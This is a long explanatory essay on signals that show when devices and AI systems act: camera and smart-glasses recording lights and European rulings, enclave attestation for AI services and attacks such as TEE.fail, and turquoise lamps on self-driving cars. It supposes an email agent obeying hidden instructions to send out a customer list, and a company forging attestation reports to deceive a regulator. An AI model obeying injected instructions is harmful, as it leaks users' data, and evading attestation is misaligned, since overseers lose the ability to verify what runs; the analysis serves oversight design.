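The light accurately showed that the camera had briefly come on, and some students noticed it, but it could not show why. To find that out, a student had to ask the district, which ran the software that was taking the pictures. A message naming the program that had opened the camera would have made the glitch explanation much harder to believe, though a student would still have needed to know what the program was for.

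People who understand the light must also be able to respond to it. When Portnoff and colleagues asked participants what they would do if their own camera came on unexpectedly, the most common answer was to cover the lens, followed by getting help. Both are easy and sensible responses for the owner of a laptop. But the question was hypothetical, and the eighteen people in the survey suggest that many owners would do nothing because they wouldn't suspect anything.

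A bystander has fewer options because she can't cover a stranger's camera, though she can walk away or ask the wearer to stop. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) reports that in August 2026, people at a children's spray pool in Boston confronted a man who, according to witnesses, was recording children with a phone and camera sunglasses. Police seized both devices, and he has pleaded not guilty to the resulting charges. The witnesses described his behavior and where he was looking, and the account doesn't mention a light. This kind of intervention requires other people nearby who are willing to confront someone.

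It is even harder for bystanders to act after they have been recorded. PPC Land (2026) reports that, according to Hamburg's data protection authority, Meta lets people who appear in a wearer's AI requests object to the use of their data for training. But the objection does not apply to data Meta has already used, and it is much more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out. To object, a bystander also has to know that she was in the picture.

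### From one laptop user to a group of bystanders

A light might work better in public because many people could see it. If each person notices it with probability *p*, and each notices or misses it independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people notices is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person nearby independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing the light, as in the printed test, the chance that at least one of ten people notices it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Fourteen people would give an even chance, and 45 a 90 percent chance. So a light that nearly everyone would miss could still expose a wearer who films in a crowd.

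People who notice the light must also know what it means. If only half do, *p* falls to 0.025 and the chance for ten people falls to about 22 percent. The person who notices may not be the one being recorded, and may say nothing.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because the same conditions can hide the light from everyone at once. Suppose bright sun makes it invisible on half of all occasions, and each person notices it with probability 0.10 on the others. The average is still 5 percent per person, but the chance that at least one of ten people notices drops from 40 percent to 33 percent. If the wearer turns so that most of the group is behind him, adding more people to the group barely raises that chance. If either everyone notices or nobody does, the chance is 5 percent for ten people, the same as for one.

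There is also little reason to expect the 5 percent figure to hold for glasses. A laptop user sits indoors at arm's length from the light, faces it and normally knows that the machine has a camera. A bystander may be several metres away, walking, in daylight, and unaware that the glasses have a camera. These differences suggest a lower rate. But people look at each other's faces when they talk, so someone in conversation with a wearer might notice a light on the frame much more often than someone doing a written test notices one above a screen. The rate is probably very different for a friend across the table and a woman walking past on a beach, and a single average would hide that difference.

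### Hamburg's examination of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses

On 10 September 2026, the Hamburg data protection authority, which oversees Meta's services in Germany, published a report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Its staff took a pair apart, intercepted the companion app's network traffic and asked Meta for the data it held. They also examined whether bystanders could see the recording light.

Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the light on Meta's smart glasses was "not easily recognizable" in many surroundings, especially outdoors and in sunshine. Only people who were close to the glasses and looking at them almost head-on could regularly tell that the glasses were recording. This is a serious limitation because people wear the glasses outdoors, and one version is a pair of sunglasses.

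The light also behaves differently depending on the model and on what the wearer is doing. PPC Land gives these details:

| Use | First generation (2023) | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asking the AI about the surroundings | Glows dimly | Stays off |

The authority thought the video signal on the second-generation glasses was somewhat easier to see because of the stronger contrast. On the first-generation glasses, taking a photo produces only a bright flash of about a second, so a bystander who looks up a moment later does not see it.

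The newer glasses' light stays off during AI use because Meta distinguishes between saving pictures and answering questions. The older glasses' light does come on for AI requests, but Hamburg found it so weak that many bystanders would miss it. An unlit light is therefore better evidence of inactivity on the older model only for someone close enough to be sure it is off.

News reports differ on which glasses the authority examined. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, names only the first-generation Wayfarer, while Nicolaus says the authority examined both generations. PPC Land says the detailed examination covered the first generation, but it also attributes findings about the second generation's light to the investigators. Most likely, the investigators took apart only the older model and observed the light on both. The findings about storage and network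 traffic may therefore not apply to the newer model, but the finding that the light stays off during AI requests was about that model.

Nicolaus criticizes the report for not always explaining how the authority reached its results. In particular, it omits the distances and angles from which the staff judged the light. Without these, nobody can repeat the test or know whether "close" meant one metre or three. The criticism matters less for the AI finding, because a light that is off can't be seen from any distance or angle.

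The authority's legal conclusion depends more on whether people understand the light than on how bright it is. Reuter quotes its view that the light coming on is not enough to inform people about what happens to their data. Wearers would have to do more, for example by displaying a pictogram or speaking to the people around them. PPC Land explains that the authority relied partly on a 2025 ruling on body cameras by the EU's highest court, under which people must learn the essential facts when the filming happens. Those facts include who is filming and why, which a light cannot convey even if everyone notices it.

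### Germany's "clearly recognizable" test

In Germany, a light that is too hard to notice could also make the glasses illegal to sell. Section 8 of the TDDDG, the country's data protection law for telecommunications and digital services, bans devices that look like everyday objects and are suited to and intended for secretly recording sound or images. Notebookcheck reports that breaking the ban can bring a fine or up to two years in prison. The Federal Network Agency enforces the ban. In 2017, under an earlier law with a similar ban, it acted against Cayla, an internet-connected doll that it classified as a surveillance device.

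The agency considers it decisive whether people can clearly recognize that the Ray-Ban Meta glasses are recording. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, reports that agency staff inspected several models from different distances and in different light. They concluded that a bystander could clearly recognize a recording from up to five metres away, so the agency sees no grounds for a ban. The agency did not give Nicolaus the documentation of the inspection and does not currently plan to publish it.

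Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said he could follow the agency's decision "in the abstract" but could have imagined a different one. Thomas Schwenke, a data protection lawyer, disagreed more openly and posted a video of himself recording with the glasses. One comment on the video, which nearly 2,000 people liked, said the light was sometimes impossible to see even for someone looking for it. A social media video is a poor way to judge a small light, but it is public, unlike the agency's inspection.

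Both authorities may have described accurately what they saw. An inspector might easily see a light at five metres in the shade and from the front, but miss it in the sun or from the side. The agency says it tried different lighting, so this can't be the whole explanation, but without its notes nobody can tell how bright the brightest conditions were.

A more basic problem with inspections is that the inspectors know the glasses have a light and are looking for it, whereas a passer-by is thinking about something else. The blue light on Portnoff and colleagues' laptops was presumably easy to see for anyone who looked at it, yet only 5 percent of people noticed it while working on paper right in front of it. An experiment could test whether passers-by notice the glasses' light by putting unsuspecting people near a wearer, turning on the light and asking them afterwards what they had seen. Neither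 authority appears to have done this.

The agency could reply that the law doesn't require every bystander to notice the light. It bans devices intended for secret recording, and a maker that fits a light and stops the camera when the light is covered has some evidence that it didn't intend secrecy. Many cameras might fail a test based on what people actually notice.

HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, puts more weight on the disguise. In August 2026 it filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Frankfurt who specialize in internet crime. It announced the complaint on 12 August (Reuters, *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses*, 2026). According to HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026), the complaint names the management of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, along with four retail chains that sell the glasses.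 HateAid argues that selling them is a criminal offence and hopes for a landmark ruling.

Its German press release, HateAid (2026), singles out the Wayfarer because people can hardly tell it from other Ray-Bans, including what the release calls the best-selling sunglasses in history. This is a good answer to the agency's test. People who see someone raise a phone know there is a camera and can look for signs that it is filming, but they have no reason to look for a light on a pair of Wayfarers. Even if they see a small white glint on the frame, they may not connect it with a camera.

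HateAid therefore wants the law to allow smart glasses only if people can recognize them as such, they are protected against tampering, and their recording is limited like that of dashcams. The complaint is an allegation, and HateAid notes that the presumption of innocence applies. *Smart Glasses* (Bergt, 2026) reports that a German consumer association also took Ray-Ban to court in November over an alleged data protection violation.

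### What European regulators asked of makers

On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a short statement on smart glasses. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, the EDPB described the statement as preliminary and named no manufacturer, and the statement does not bind any particular company. It still matters because the authorities that adopted it enforce the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law.

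The board agrees with Hamburg about the present lights. In a passage SmarterArticles quotes, it says current indicators "leave many non-users unaware that their data is being processed". A written privacy notice doesn't solve this, because the maker cannot contact passers-by.

SmarterArticles and 何 (2026), in *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益*, describe what the board wants makers to consider:

- lights that people can see in many lighting conditions;
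- sounds, such as a shutter click;
- spoken commands, so that people nearby hear the wearer start a recording;
- Bluetooth alerts to nearby phones whose owners have opted in;
- frames that look different from ordinary glasses.

The board also wants these signals to be impossible or at least difficult to disable, and wants recording to stop when something covers the indicator. In footnotes, it warns that a light does not help some people with visual impairments and that others could mistake a white one for a reflection of the sun. Meta had already enlarged its light after Ireland's data protection authority criticized the one on the 2021 glasses, but people could still mistake a larger white light for a reflection.

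Some of these proposals would help people understand the signal as well as notice it. Most people already know what a shutter click means, and a spoken command can be even clearer. Distinctive frames would let bystanders know in advance that the glasses have a camera, so they would know to look for a light. Such frames would also make the glasses less attractive to many buyers, which is presumably why makers have avoided them.

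A phone alert could describe in words what the glasses are doing, which a light cannot, but people would have to opt in. If one person in ten did so and ten people were nearby, the chance that at least one would receive the alert is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, again under the doubtful assumption of independence. That person would then have to look at the phone and warn the others. The alert would also not show who is in the picture.

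The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) says that wearers should tell people explicitly when they use the glasses. But a company that decides how and why to process the images has its own duty to inform people, and should not rely on the wearer to fulfil it. This holds even when the wearer is filming for purely private purposes and the GDPR does not apply to him. The statement gives the example of an AI provider that analyses an image with other people in it to answer the wearer's question. The light on Meta's newer glasses stays off during this use.

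Clearer signals would not remove every objection. The board points out that even people who can recognize smart glasses may dislike the possibility of being filmed and become less spontaneous around them. A brighter light can show people that they are being recorded without giving them a say in it. Some authorities prefer to restrict where the glasses can be used. According to 何, Norway's government plans to ask parliament for a temporary ban on AI glasses in certain public places, and Oslo has banned camera glasses in its schools.

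## Secure enclaves and remote proof of what is running

Lights, sounds and unusual frames help only people near the device. An overseer who wants to know which AI agent a company is running in a distant data centre needs a message that only the hardware could have produced. Some processors can provide one using a secure enclave.

### Keeping the kernel out

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory and keys other software on the machine, including the kernel, cannot read.

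According to Apple's security guide (2024), the Secure Enclave in iPhones and recent Macs encrypts its memory with a random key generated at each start and attaches a check value to every block it writes. If the enclave reads back a block with the wrong check value, it stops accepting requests until the device restarts. Each chip also gets a unique root key at the factory. Software can use that key through the enclave to encrypt data but can't extract it, and Apple says that neither it nor its suppliers can see the key.

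A large AI model needs far more memory and computing power than a phone's enclave has. Server processors therefore protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and a design from Arm as prominent versions. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell this protection as "confidential computing".

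### Attestation step by step

An enclave is of little use to an overseer who can't tell whether the server has one, or what is running inside it. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which program it has loaded, fills that gap:

1. The overseer sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The hardware supplies a fingerprint of the program, a short number computed from the program's contents as it loaded.
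3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The overseer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with a published one.

In practice the signed message usually contains one more item, a public key that belongs to the program in the enclave:

report = Sign(chip key; fingerprint, random number, enclave's public key)

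The overseer encrypts all later messages to the enclave with the enclave's public key. Without this encryption, a dishonest server could pass along a genuine report from another machine and then read the overseer's data.

A random number from the user's device prevents the server from replaying an old report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service before Meta launched it. The service's reports contained no random number from the user's phone, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely, and phones would have kept trusting the impostor.

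The fingerprint prevents anyone from replacing the program, since changing a single byte changes the fingerprint. But it covers only what its designers included. In the WhatsApp service, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, and the fingerprint left out a description of the machine's hardware. Trail of Bits found that a malicious insider could have used either gap to access users' messages while the signature stayed valid.

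The signature prevents the server from making up a report, and no one can copy the key to an ordinary computer because it stays inside the chip. The chipmaker's certificate also shows which security updates the chip has. The WhatsApp service had instead relied on the firmware to report its own version, so firmware with a known flaw could have reported an updated one.

Comparing the fingerprint with a published one prevents the operator from running a private variant. A fingerprint is a long string of digits and is informative only if someone can look up the program it belongs to. If the operator handed out fingerprints privately, it could give different ones to different people. The services below therefore use a log that lets the operator add entries but not remove them without being noticed.

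Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and did not fix the other eight, which were minor. The auditors regard the issues as mistakes in building the service rather than flaws in the idea of an enclave, but they expect other companies to make the same mistakes.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple sends AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop to a service called Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose software fingerprints match a release in a public log can read it. If Apple secretly changed the software, devices would not send data to it. Apple could still change the software openly, but researchers could then find the new version in the log.

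Outsiders can check a good deal of this for themselves. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of its appearance in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools with which anyone who has a suitable Mac can:

- check that the log is consistent;
- download the program that belongs to each entry;
- run a slightly modified copy and try to break it;
- read the source code of some important parts.

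Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to make a server run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

The hardware is much harder to check. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees about it, since Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the reports. Apple also designs the server chips and writes the program on the phone that checks them. To make up for this, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the inspection when the servers reach the data centre. According to its certification pages, Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares the machines. The public can read the auditor's report but can't inspect the servers.

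In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation now depends on at least two independent chip vendors. Apple also keeps a log of all the Google hardware involved. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the two companies wrote open-source software for the layer that runs the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple said when it announced the expansion that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

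The service now also does more than answer single requests. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, saved a table of contents from Apple's security guide that lists an agent able to use tools over a persistent connection. Apple devices can therefore verify the software behind an AI agent as well as behind a chatbot.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

The WhatsApp service that Trail of Bits audited summarizes messages and suggests replies, and Meta says that neither the company nor anyone else can read the messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a similar check by the user's phone. The servers have AMD and Nvidia processors, and the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log of fingerprints, so Meta depends on other companies for both the signing keys and the log. This dependence is an advantage over Apple's original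 design.

Outsiders can check less of the software, however:

| Component | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Programs, lists of withdrawn versions, identities of authorized servers | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can obtain and inspect them |
| AI models and system prompts | The log shows when Meta changes one, but not what it contains |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The components in the second row may matter most to an overseer, because the model and its instructions largely determine what an AI agent does. A flawless program can still run a model with terrible instructions. The security firm NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the service for Meta, noted that complete verification would require all files to be open and covered by attestation.

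Users can also turn on a log of what their phone sends to the service, including the signed reports, and save it. Few people will read a signed report, but someone who suspects a problem could pass it to an expert.

### Nvidia's processors

Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors, so an enclave on the main processor alone would leave them exposed. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to the graphics processor, which runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed and produces its own attestation report. The protected virtual machine checks this report against Nvidia's reference values before sending the graphics processor any data. In Meta's system, the virtual machine shuts down if the values don't match.

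A customer who controls the software in the virtual machine can make the same comparison. A match shows that the processor is genuine and runs Nvidia-approved firmware, but it doesn't show what that firmware does.

NVIDIA promises that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Meta is more cautious in its paper about the H100, the GPU it uses. The H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the links between H100s running the same AI model. Meta considers it hard to intercept data at either point because of the high speeds and the way the parts are packaged. The newer Blackwell generation, which Apple uses in Google's data centres, can encrypt the links.

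### What a valid signature proves

If every step succeeds, the overseer has good evidence that a particular program was loaded on a particular kind of genuine hardware. The strength of that evidence depends on the enclave's design, whether the list of approved fingerprints is current, and how the chipmaker handles its keys, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out. Attestation doesn't prove that the program is harmless or record what it did after it loaded.

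Apple's Private Cloud Compute has already run approved software with a security flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, records that someone with a privileged network position might have been able to make the service leak sensitive information. Apple has since fixed the flaw. Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Apple paid the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw that could redirect data from its AI servers. This was probably the same flaw, since Apple offers that amount for attacks from a privileged network position. A server with the flaw would have passed attestation because it was running exactly the program Apple had published.

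An AI agent can also cause harm when its software has no fault of this kind. Suppose a company runs an agent in an enclave to handle its staff's email. The security team has read the program, published its fingerprint and set up an hourly check. An email then arrives with hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent's model follows them, and the agent sends the list with the same mail tool it uses for ordinary replies.

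Suppose an email changes what an AI agent does without changing its program. At the next check, the security team sends a new random number, and the report comes back with that number, the approved fingerprint and a valid signature. The report is correct, because the fingerprint covers only the program. Adding emails to the fingerprint wouldn't help, because it would then change with every message and match no published value.

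A valid attestation report accurately indicates that the approved program was loaded. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the agent is behaving well, much as people wrongly take an unlit indicator light on smart glasses to mean that the camera is off.

Attestation is more useful against hidden instructions when the approved program itself limits what the agent can do. In Meta's service, for example, the model can write a web search if a user asks about recent news. The search text leaves the enclave in readable form and goes through Meta to a search company. Meta allows at most five searches per request, each of up to 100 characters, and gives hidden instructions as one reason for limiting the number of searches. A hidden instruction could therefore make the model send out at most 500 characters of search text per request, however persuasive it was.

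Meta also designs the model and its prompts to put as little as possible into each search. This safeguard is weaker than the numerical limits, because a model can fail to follow its prompt and outsiders can't read the prompt, while they can presumably find the limits in the program. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta says that hidden instructions can't expose any data to outsiders because the features share data with no one. That claim is too strong when web search is on, though users can turn the searches off and see the exact text of each one.

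### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Everything so far assumes that the chip keeps its secrets. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in servers:

| Attack | Hardware affected | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type | Physical access to the server |
| WireTap | Enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server |
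| TEE.fail | Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's confidential computing | Physical access and control of the kernel, with equipment costing under $1,000 |

The memory types come from SecurityWeek, the access requirement for TEE.fail from Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the cost from Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*.

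*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to the same weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice under the same key, the encrypted version is identical both times, and someone with access to the memory can exploit that repetition.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. The researchers wrote on their website that they had extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with an attestation key can sign a report about any program, even one running outside an enclave. The team used extracted keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI programs unprotected on Nvidia hardware. This worked because the check on the graphics processor relies on the protected virtual machine on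 the main processor.

Intel and AMD both published advisories on TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Both say physical attacks fall outside the protection they promise. That is reasonable for the customers who first bought these products. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company worries mainly about network intruders and other tenants of the same machine, and the cloud company guards the building.

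It is less satisfactory for services that promise more. Meta's paper lists physical attacks among the threats to Private Processing and names memory encryption as a defence, but these attacks defeat memory encryption. Meta also relies on ordinary physical security at its data centres and on routing that makes one user's requests hard to pick out.

An update can't repair the weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor. An older Intel enclave for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption every time it wrote to memory, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

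Enclaves have also failed without anyone touching the machine. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's enclaves, and a fault that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their own internal code. An overseer can often deal with such failures by refusing reports from chips that lack the latest security updates. That doesn't work for TEE.fail, because a fully updated machine is also vulnerable and its report looks no different.

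Apple's expansion into Google's data centres relies on Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing, both of which TEE.fail had defeated eight months earlier. Apple says it doesn't depend on these technologies alone. It also requires two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough to fool a phone. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of this arrangement.

### When the owner is the party being checked

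An intruder would struggle to get the access that TEE.fail requires, because he would have to get into a guarded building, open the right server and control its kernel. A company that owns the server already has this access, just as the wearer of smart glasses controls the glasses. A company that runs large AI models can also easily afford the $1,000 cost.

Suppose a regulator has approved one AI model, but the company wants to run another. If the company can extract an attestation key from one of its own processors, it can respond to the regulator's random number with a signed report that the approved model is running, while the other model runs outside any enclave. The report would include the fresh number, a matching fingerprint and a valid signature, so the regulator could not tell from it that the company was running a different model.

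Many existing defences were not designed to stop a company from deceiving a regulator. Meta publishes a list of authorized processors so that phones reject a report from a chip that an outsider has bought and attacked at home. Apple routes requests so that someone who has compromised a few servers can't steer a particular person's data to them. Both protect users from outsiders and rogue employees, but a dishonest company would be using processors already on its own list.

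Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to the Apple and Meta services, for NCC Group. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, they judged that user data was well protected from insiders, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. In the design they reviewed, a central Google system, rather than the user's phone, checks the enclave's report and vouches for the server. Google also designs the chips that run the AI models.

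The reviewers considered some such power unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware could always add a hidden way to get data out. Some mathematical methods allow computing on data without revealing it. Anderson and colleagues rule them out for now because running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle.

A company that cheated would take some risk, because technicians would have to modify the server, and they or other staff who noticed could report it. Attestation also makes casual dishonesty harder, since a manager can't just have someone edit a status message. How much this deters a company depends on what it stands to gain, which could be a great deal for an AI company that wants to avoid a restriction on its best model.

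An overseer can improve its position by dividing the work among parties with different interests. Apple's arrangement with Google partly does this, because one company writes the software, another runs the machines and others make the chips. But the companies are business partners and share an interest in the service's success. A regulator would want someone who gains nothing from a favourable report to hold at least one of the keys or logs. It would also need some control over physical access, such as its own tamper-evident seals on the servers or inspectors who can visit without notice.

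## Showing that an AI agent is acting

Attestation can show an overseer which program an AI agent is running, but not whether the agent is currently acting. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car needs to know whether it is acting, as does a user whose agent can access her bank account. If some part of the machine has to switch on whenever the agent acts, a maker could wire a light to that part, as with a camera.

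### Four premises

Written out, the argument for carrying the camera light over to actions is:

1. A camera light works because recording needs one physical part to have power.
2. An agent's actions also have to pass through one physical part.
3. That part has no other use, so it is idle when the agent is not acting.
4. Activity in that part is what the observer needs to know about.

The premise about cameras holds for any light on the sensor's own power line. Whether the others hold depends on the agent.

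| | Robot or automated car | Browser agent on the user's own computer | Agent on a server with the user's passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its actions pass through one physical part? | Yes, or a few: the motors | Only through parts that all programs share | Not through any part near the user |
| Is that part otherwise idle? | In a robot, yes. In a car that people also drive, no | No | No |
| Is its activity what the observer needs to know about? | Largely | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

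For the purpose of an indicator light, a small delivery robot is the AI agent most like a camera. It can't move unless current reaches its motors, and someone standing in its way mainly needs to know whether it might move. A light on the motors' power line would come on whenever the motors had power, even if an intruder had taken over all the robot's software.

An indicator is harder to design for cars, because the steering and brakes operate whether a person or an automated system is driving. A light wired to the steering motor would be on during every trip. People outside want to know who is in control, and in a car that a person can also drive, software usually determines that. The maker could add a single switch that carries all the automated system's commands and wire the light to it. A car with no steering wheel avoids this problem because the automated system is driving whenever the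 car moves, but the light would then show only what type of car it is, which a painted sign could do as well.

Hardware on a personal computer is better suited to showing that a person is acting than that an AI agent is. An agent that uses a browser on the user's own computer might need 30 clicks to order a pair of shoes, but these clicks are messages between programs and never go through the mouse. The processor and network hardware carry them, but those parts are busy with other work most of the day, so their activity is a poor sign that an agent is acting. The mouse and keyboard can show that a person is acting because software can't press a physical key.

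An agent on a server can act while all the user's devices are off. If it has her password, her bank can't easily tell its payments from hers. The company running the server could give each agent its own key, kept in a chip that only signs that agent's requests. The chip would work somewhat like the camera's sensor, because it would be idle when the agent was. The bank could also recognize its signature. But the chip might sign hundreds of harmless requests a day, so a list of what it had signed would be more useful than a light, which would reveal little about any one request.

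### Turquoise lamps on automated cars

The car industry has developed an indicator for automated driving. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the car only supports a human driver, who must keep watching the road. From Level 3 up, the automated system drives, but at Level 3 it works only in limited conditions and a person must be ready to take over. Someone outside the car may not be able to tell whether a person who isn't watching the road is negligently using a Level 2 system or lawfully using a Level 3 one.

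Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, traces the idea of an outside signal that a car is driving itself to 2011, when Nevada was writing rules for automated cars. Bruce Breslow, then head of the state's motor vehicle department, called it the "Bresbulb". The engineering association SAE International issued J3134, a recommended practice for lamps that give this signal, in May 2019. The current revision, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines on how the lamps should perform and when they should switch on. SAE chose turquoise because it stands out from a car's other lamps.

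In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz got permission to use the lamps in California and Nevada. The company says they are in the front and rear lights and the door mirrors, and glow steadily while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, is active. It says the lamps let police tell whether the driver is allowed to do something other than drive.

California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 480* (2025), an analysis of a bill on the lamps, gives another reason for them. Pedestrians and drivers often look for eye contact before they move, and the lamps warn them that the person behind the wheel isn't driving. This is a good argument for lamps on a robotaxi in a city, but it hardly applies to Drive Pilot, the only system that had these permits, which worked only on highways, in daylight and below 40 miles per hour. The case for Drive Pilot's lamps rested mostly on their usefulness to the police.

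### When a false signal is the dangerous one

A false signal is probably more harmful than a missed one for lamps that show a car is driving itself, whereas the reverse is true for camera lights. If the lamp stays dark while the car drives itself, an officer may stop someone who has done nothing wrong. If the lamp is on when a person should be driving, the officer may fail to stop a driver who is asleep.

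Some drivers would also want to fake a turquoise lamp because it could let them use their phones undisturbed, whereas almost nobody has a comparable reason to fake a camera light.

Smith found turquoise lamps on cars from several makers in a Chinese shopping mall, although the cars had only Level 2 features. He writes that "maybe no but also maybe yes" is not a good enough answer for an officer who sees such a lamp and wonders whether the person inside should be paying attention. Smith wants regulators to look out for the colour on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles.

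A turquoise lamp is a reliable sign that a car's automated system is active only as long as the law keeps that colour off other cars. Even if a maker ties its own lamp perfectly to its automated system, someone else can fit a turquoise lamp to a car that has no such system, and an observer can't tell the two apart by colour.

The draft rules do link the lamps to the automated system on cars that nobody has tampered with. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes the proposal by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The lamps could come on only while the automated system drives and nobody has to watch the road, and they would have to go off as soon as someone had to watch it. All the lamps on a car would switch together, and none could flash.

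GTB, a group of vehicle-lighting experts, drafted *ADS marker lamps* (2026) for the United Nations body that harmonizes vehicle rules. The draft has the lamps come on automatically and prohibits manual switching. A September version calls for electrical connections that ensure this. Both versions still depend on the automated system to report correctly that it is driving, so anyone relying on the lamps must also trust at least some of the car's software.

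### Where the lamps are legal

California's bill became law on 6 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB480* (2025). Automated vehicles may carry the lamps from 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters. The law exempts the lamps from the state's rule that front lights be white or yellow and rear lights red, but it does not require vehicles to have them.

The lamps would also be optional under the federal proposal, which would allow four to eight per vehicle in cyan, a color close to turquoise. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026) reports that the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and says it lacks the information to make the lamps compulsory. Comments were due by 25 November 2026.

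Because the lamps would be optional, a car with no lamp lit could have a human driver, or it could be driving itself and have no lamps installed. Bystanders could therefore rely only on a lit lamp, whereas people rely on an unlit camera light as a sign that they aren't being recorded.

The June version of the United Nations draft required the lamps on cars, buses and trucks, but the September version covers only vehicles whose makers choose to fit them. It also tentatively says that countries could still prohibit them. Making the lamps widely visible has had more support. TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) records that experts from France and Japan wanted lamps that both pedestrians and police can see from every side.

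Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry, by contrast, ordered carmakers to stop fitting the lamps because the national lighting standard allows only white, yellow, amber and red. Road users had also complained that some were too bright or sat at eye level. The ministry had not decided what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already had them.

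A lamp bright enough to see at noon can dazzle people at night. GTB's June draft therefore sets separate limits for the front lamps, 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night. (A candela measures how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction.) A recording light on smart glasses must also be visible in sunlight, but the glasses have much less room for a lamp.

Mercedes-Benz has dropped the automated driving system that its turquoise lamps signaled. WardsAuto reports that the 2026 S-Class will have a more capable driver-assistance system in the United States, but the human will remain responsible for driving. Under SAE's scheme, such a system shouldn't light a turquoise lamp. For later models, the company is working on a Level 3 system that operates at higher speeds.

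### Whether people treat marked cars differently

The evidence in favour of the lamps comes largely from companies that want them. *ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on field tests and customer studies by Mercedes-Benz, reports high interest and positive feedback. Customers' approval of a feature on their own cars is little evidence of how it affects pedestrians. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, told California legislators that studies at the University of Michigan and Ulm University found that a new colour helped people understand they were seeing a different kind of vehicle. That supports choosing turquoise over white, but doesn't necessarily show that cars need the lamp at all.

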